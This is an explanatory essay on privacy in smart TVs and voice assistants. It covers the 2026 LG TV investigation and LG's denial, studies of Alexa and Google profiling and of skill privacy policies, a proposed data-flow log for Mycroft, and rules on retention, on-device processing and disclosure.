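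The claim that LG televisions listen in on their owners comes from an investigation published in early September 2026 by Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, with Level1Techs and independent security researchers. They recorded the network traffic of retail sets, decrypted LG's software and took full control of some of them. CyberInsider reports that the sets repeatedly scanned the home network and identified phones, printers, smartwatches and heating equipment. The team estimated that one television could exchange about 4 gigabytes of data related to automatic content recognition (ACR) a month.

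The audio findings came from a different kind of test, in which the researchers took control of a set and recorded sound through its microphone and other audio sources. An LG G5 kept recording while disconnected from the network, and the researchers retrieved the audio after reconnecting it. The tests show what an attacker could do with a compromised television, but as CyberInsider points out, they do not establish that LG secretly records conversations. Malwarebytes' *LG TV flaws could let attackers listen in, even in standby mode* (2026) likewise separates the findings about LG's intended design from those that depend on security flaws.

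LG denied the claim about secret recording. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *‘They’re lying’: LG denies ‘spy TV’ claims* (2026), it said its televisions process voice data only while someone holds the voice button on the remote, or after the set recognises a wake word such as "Hi LG". The wake word works only if the owner has turned on far-field voice recognition. LG said that the set checks for the wake word locally, deletes that audio immediately and sends nothing to LG unless it finds a match. The audio tests do not contradict this account, because the researchers had replaced LG's control of the television with their own.

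LG conceded the network scanning but called it standard across modern smart televisions, according to The Next Web's *LG denies the standby recording*. It had not responded to a claim that its sets store voice commands unencrypted. On automatic content recognition (ACR), LG said that without the owner's consent, "ACR data is not used for advertising purposes", which does not rule out collecting the data. In 2013, LG had similarly defended itself by distinguishing between the data its sets sent and the data its servers kept.

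Gamers Nexus accused LG of lying and complained that the company had not said whether it was fixing the security flaws. LG's statement on recording is at least specific enough to test by leaving an unmodified set on standby, speaking near it and checking whether it stores or sends audio. If the set did, LG's denial would be useful to a regulator. Legal action against LG had begun by November 2026, but there was no report of LG changing its network scanning or content recognition in response to the September findings.

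Outside tests can also show whether a privacy setting works. *Testing Smart TV Tracking*, by the product reviewer RTINGS, compared network traffic from several TV brands with automatic content recognition (ACR) on and off. Turning ACR off generally stopped the ACR traffic that testers could identify, but they often could not separate it from other background communication. The settings were also confusing or hard to find. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* is less reassuring. LG's 2013 admission is a reason to keep testing.

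### When the statements are too vague to be false

A regulator can punish a company for a false statement only if the statement is definite. Audits of voice assistants have found many statements too vague or incomplete for a regulator to act on.

Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Your Echos are Heard*, tested whether what people say to Alexa affects the advertising they see. They set up Amazon accounts with different invented interests, such as fashion or pets, and used Alexa skills that matched each interest. They compared the advertisements each account received, and the prices advertisers bid to reach it, with those for a control account. Some advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for accounts with an Alexa history. The researchers concluded that Amazon used Alexa interactions to target advertising, and that Amazon and the skills' developers often did not disclose their practices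 clearly.

Amazon had said in 2018 that it did not use voice recordings for targeted advertising. It disputed the study's conclusions but acknowledged that buying something or requesting a song through Alexa could influence the ads a customer saw. Both statements can be true because a company can keep the audio out of its advertising system and still use a record of what the customer asked for. An ordinary customer who read the 2018 statement would probably not guess that their requests could affect the ads they saw.

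Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, looked for profiles that voice assistant companies hold on their users. In their view, the Alexa study had inferred profiles indirectly from advertising and covered only third-party skills. They created new accounts and asked questions suited to an invented person, such as someone interested in luxury goods. They then used the companies' data access tools to request all the data they held on each account, including labels such as "high income". Over 20 months they ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries.

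Google and Amazon assigned labels, but Apple's data contained none for Siri. Google sometimes labelled an account that nobody had used, and the same questions could produce different labels at different times. Labels took days or weeks to appear. For both Google and Amazon, asking questions by voice could produce different labels from typing them on the web.

The researchers could do this only because privacy laws in Europe and California require companies to hand over personal data on request. Outsiders learned much more from that disclosure than from the privacy policies, which mentioned profiling but gave few details of how it worked. Apple's lack of labels is consistent with its statement that it does not use Siri data for marketing profiles, but the results would not include any profile that a company left out of its reply.

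Many of the apps that other companies make for voice assistants did not even link to a privacy policy. Liao, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Policies for Voice Assistant Applications*, collected the store pages of 64,720 Alexa skills and 2,201 Google Assistant apps. Only 17,952 of the skills, or 28%, linked to a policy. The rest did not necessarily break the rules, because Amazon required a policy only from skills that collected personal information. Google required one from every app, yet 234 had none.

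Some skills linked to privacy policies that were not useful. Using software, the team found 1,117 skills whose policies described no data practices, and confirmed this by hand. One policy was a sample text that invited other developers to use the same link. A children's skill about brushing teeth linked to a page with only the words "Privacy Policy". Another skill's store page listed the customer's name, email address and phone number as required, but its policy mentioned none of them. Some of Amazon's and Google's own apps also broke their platform's rules on privacy policies.

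Liao and colleagues compared the policies with the apps' descriptions, not their behaviour. Developers run the apps on their own servers, so the researchers couldn't inspect the code, and apparently neither could Amazon's reviewers. Mismatches between policy and practice could therefore be more common than the study found. The study is also six years old, and Google closed its store for such apps in 2023. But it shows that requiring developers to publish a policy achieves little when the platform doesn't check the policy's content.

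### Logs of who received the data

A log generated automatically when data moves would be harder to keep vague than a policy. In *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, Huynh, Seymour and colleagues (2023) built one for Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant, to find out whether speech-based products lack such logs for technical reasons.

Code added to the Mycroft voice assistant ran at the points where Mycroft interprets a request, passes it to a skill and receives a reply. For each request, the code recorded which skill ran, what personal data it sent, which outside service received the data and what came back. A separate skill stored these records and could link them into a chain from the spoken request to the final answer. When someone asked which services had received their personal data, this skill searched the chain and replied with a sentence about the user's location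 and the service that had received it.

Amazon or Google could not simply copy this, because their systems keep the assistant separate from the apps. Huynh and colleagues propose two levels of logging. At the simpler level, the platform would record every time an app asked for personal data, including when it asked and the request that led to it. Apps already have to ask through the platform, so this would need no help from developers. iPhones have a similar feature, the App Privacy Report. The log would not show where an app sent the data afterwards.

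The second level would follow the data through the app to other companies. A platform that can see an app's code could check it automatically before publication and add the logging. Amazon can't do this with Alexa skills that run on their developers' servers, so it would have to trust developers to report honestly or change how skills work. The researchers regard running skills on developers' servers as a design choice too, one that sacrificed privacy.

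They conclude that the absence of such logs is "fundamentally a business decision rather than a technical limitation". Their evidence supports this well for the simpler log but less well for the second level, since they modified the individual skills they wanted to track and did not have to persuade thousands of developers to cooperate. They also did not estimate what logging would cost Amazon or Google, or ask either company why it had not built such logs. They acknowledge that full logs would be a considerable technical and business challenge.

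A log also creates a privacy risk, because anyone in the house could ask what another person had been doing. The researchers suggest checking the speaker's voice or asking for confirmation on a phone, and storing less precise times and places. A log of data sent to apps would not cover how Amazon uses recordings internally, such as for human review or to train software.

### Limiting the data itself

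Rules could also restrict what companies receive, keep or use, whether or not anyone reads the disclosures. The main options are requiring companies to process speech on the device, requiring them to delete recordings after a short period by default, and banning secondary uses, meaning any use other than answering the request.

The table compares them for an imaginary household that makes five recordings a day for five years and never changes a setting. The numbers come from simple multiplication and are only illustrative.

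| Rule | Recordings sent to the company | Recordings held after five years | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep until the owner deletes | 9,125 | 9,125 | Request the account's data |
| Delete after 18 months | 9,125 | About 2,740 | Request the account's data |
| Delete after 28 days | 9,125 | 140 | Request the account's data |
| Process speech only on the device | 0 | 0 | Watch the home network's traffic |
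| Ban secondary uses, with no time limit | 9,125 | 9,125 | Mostly by inspecting the company |

On-device processing goes furthest, and it would also keep the audio of a false activation at home. The request itself may not stay private, though. Apple has transcribed many Siri requests on newer iPhones since 2021, but a question about the weather or a restaurant still has to reach a server as text. On-device processing also requires a more powerful processor in the speaker. Amazon's argument that generative AI needs the cloud is plausible for long, open-ended conversations, but less so for simple requests such as setting a timer.

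A short retention period is easier to apply to speakers that people already own. The 28 days in the table is the median that owners chose in Malkin and colleagues' survey. That limit would remove about 98% of the imaginary household's stored recordings without the owner or a visitor having to do anything. But staff could still hear a recording in the first week, and a company could keep transcripts or software trained on the audio unless the rule covered those too. Companies would also lose old recordings that help them correct speech recognition, which could matter most for people whose accents their software handles badly.

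Bans on secondary use address the uses that owners in that survey disliked most, such as advertising and sharing with other companies. They allow a company to keep recordings that the owner wants, such as those of a child. They are the hardest of the three to verify, since a recording used for advertising produces the same network traffic as one used only to answer a question. Experiments with invented customers can detect some advertising uses, but they can't show whether a recording helped to train a model.

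In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its children's privacy rule, COPPA, to bar companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely. The rule also requires them to publish a written retention policy.

### Whether disclosure helps or replaces stronger rules

Supporters of disclosure can argue that stronger rules depend on it. A regulator enforcing a 28-day limit needs to know what the company stores, and researchers need data access rights to check. Under the amended children's rule, for example, parents and regulators can compare a company's published retention period with the recordings it still holds. Disclosure also helped the case against Amazon, in which one of the charges was based on the company's promises to parents. It may also be the only measure that can pass, in which case some information is better than none.

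Critics reply that a notice can make a practice look settled, because a company that has explained its data collection and offered a button can say that customers agreed. Vizio, another television maker, paid $2.2 million in 2017 to settle FTC and New Jersey charges over viewing data. It paid another $17 million in a 2019 class action and agreed to show notices on screen and let owners accept or refuse data sharing, according to MediaPost's *Texas Sues Smart TV Companies Over Privacy*. Other makers kept collecting viewing data after both settlements, and Texas later sued five of them over much the same practice. RTINGS's *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* reports that Samsung's settlement with Texas again centred on consent and clearer screens.

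These settlements improved things, since asking owners first is better than collecting data by default. But each one only required companies to ask more clearly, and owners tend to press "Next". Regulators could have asked for a limit on how long the companies stored viewing data.

It is hard to show that disclosure rules have kept lawmakers from limiting what companies do with recordings. The US House of Representatives easily passed a disclosure bill on hidden microphones, while Congress has passed no general limit on how long companies may keep adults' voice recordings. Critics could argue that the easy bill took the place of the difficult one, but the difficult one might have failed anyway, because companies have more to lose from it and would lobby harder against it. The European Union has both kinds of rule in the same regulation, so a duty to inform does not always prevent limits on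 storage and use.
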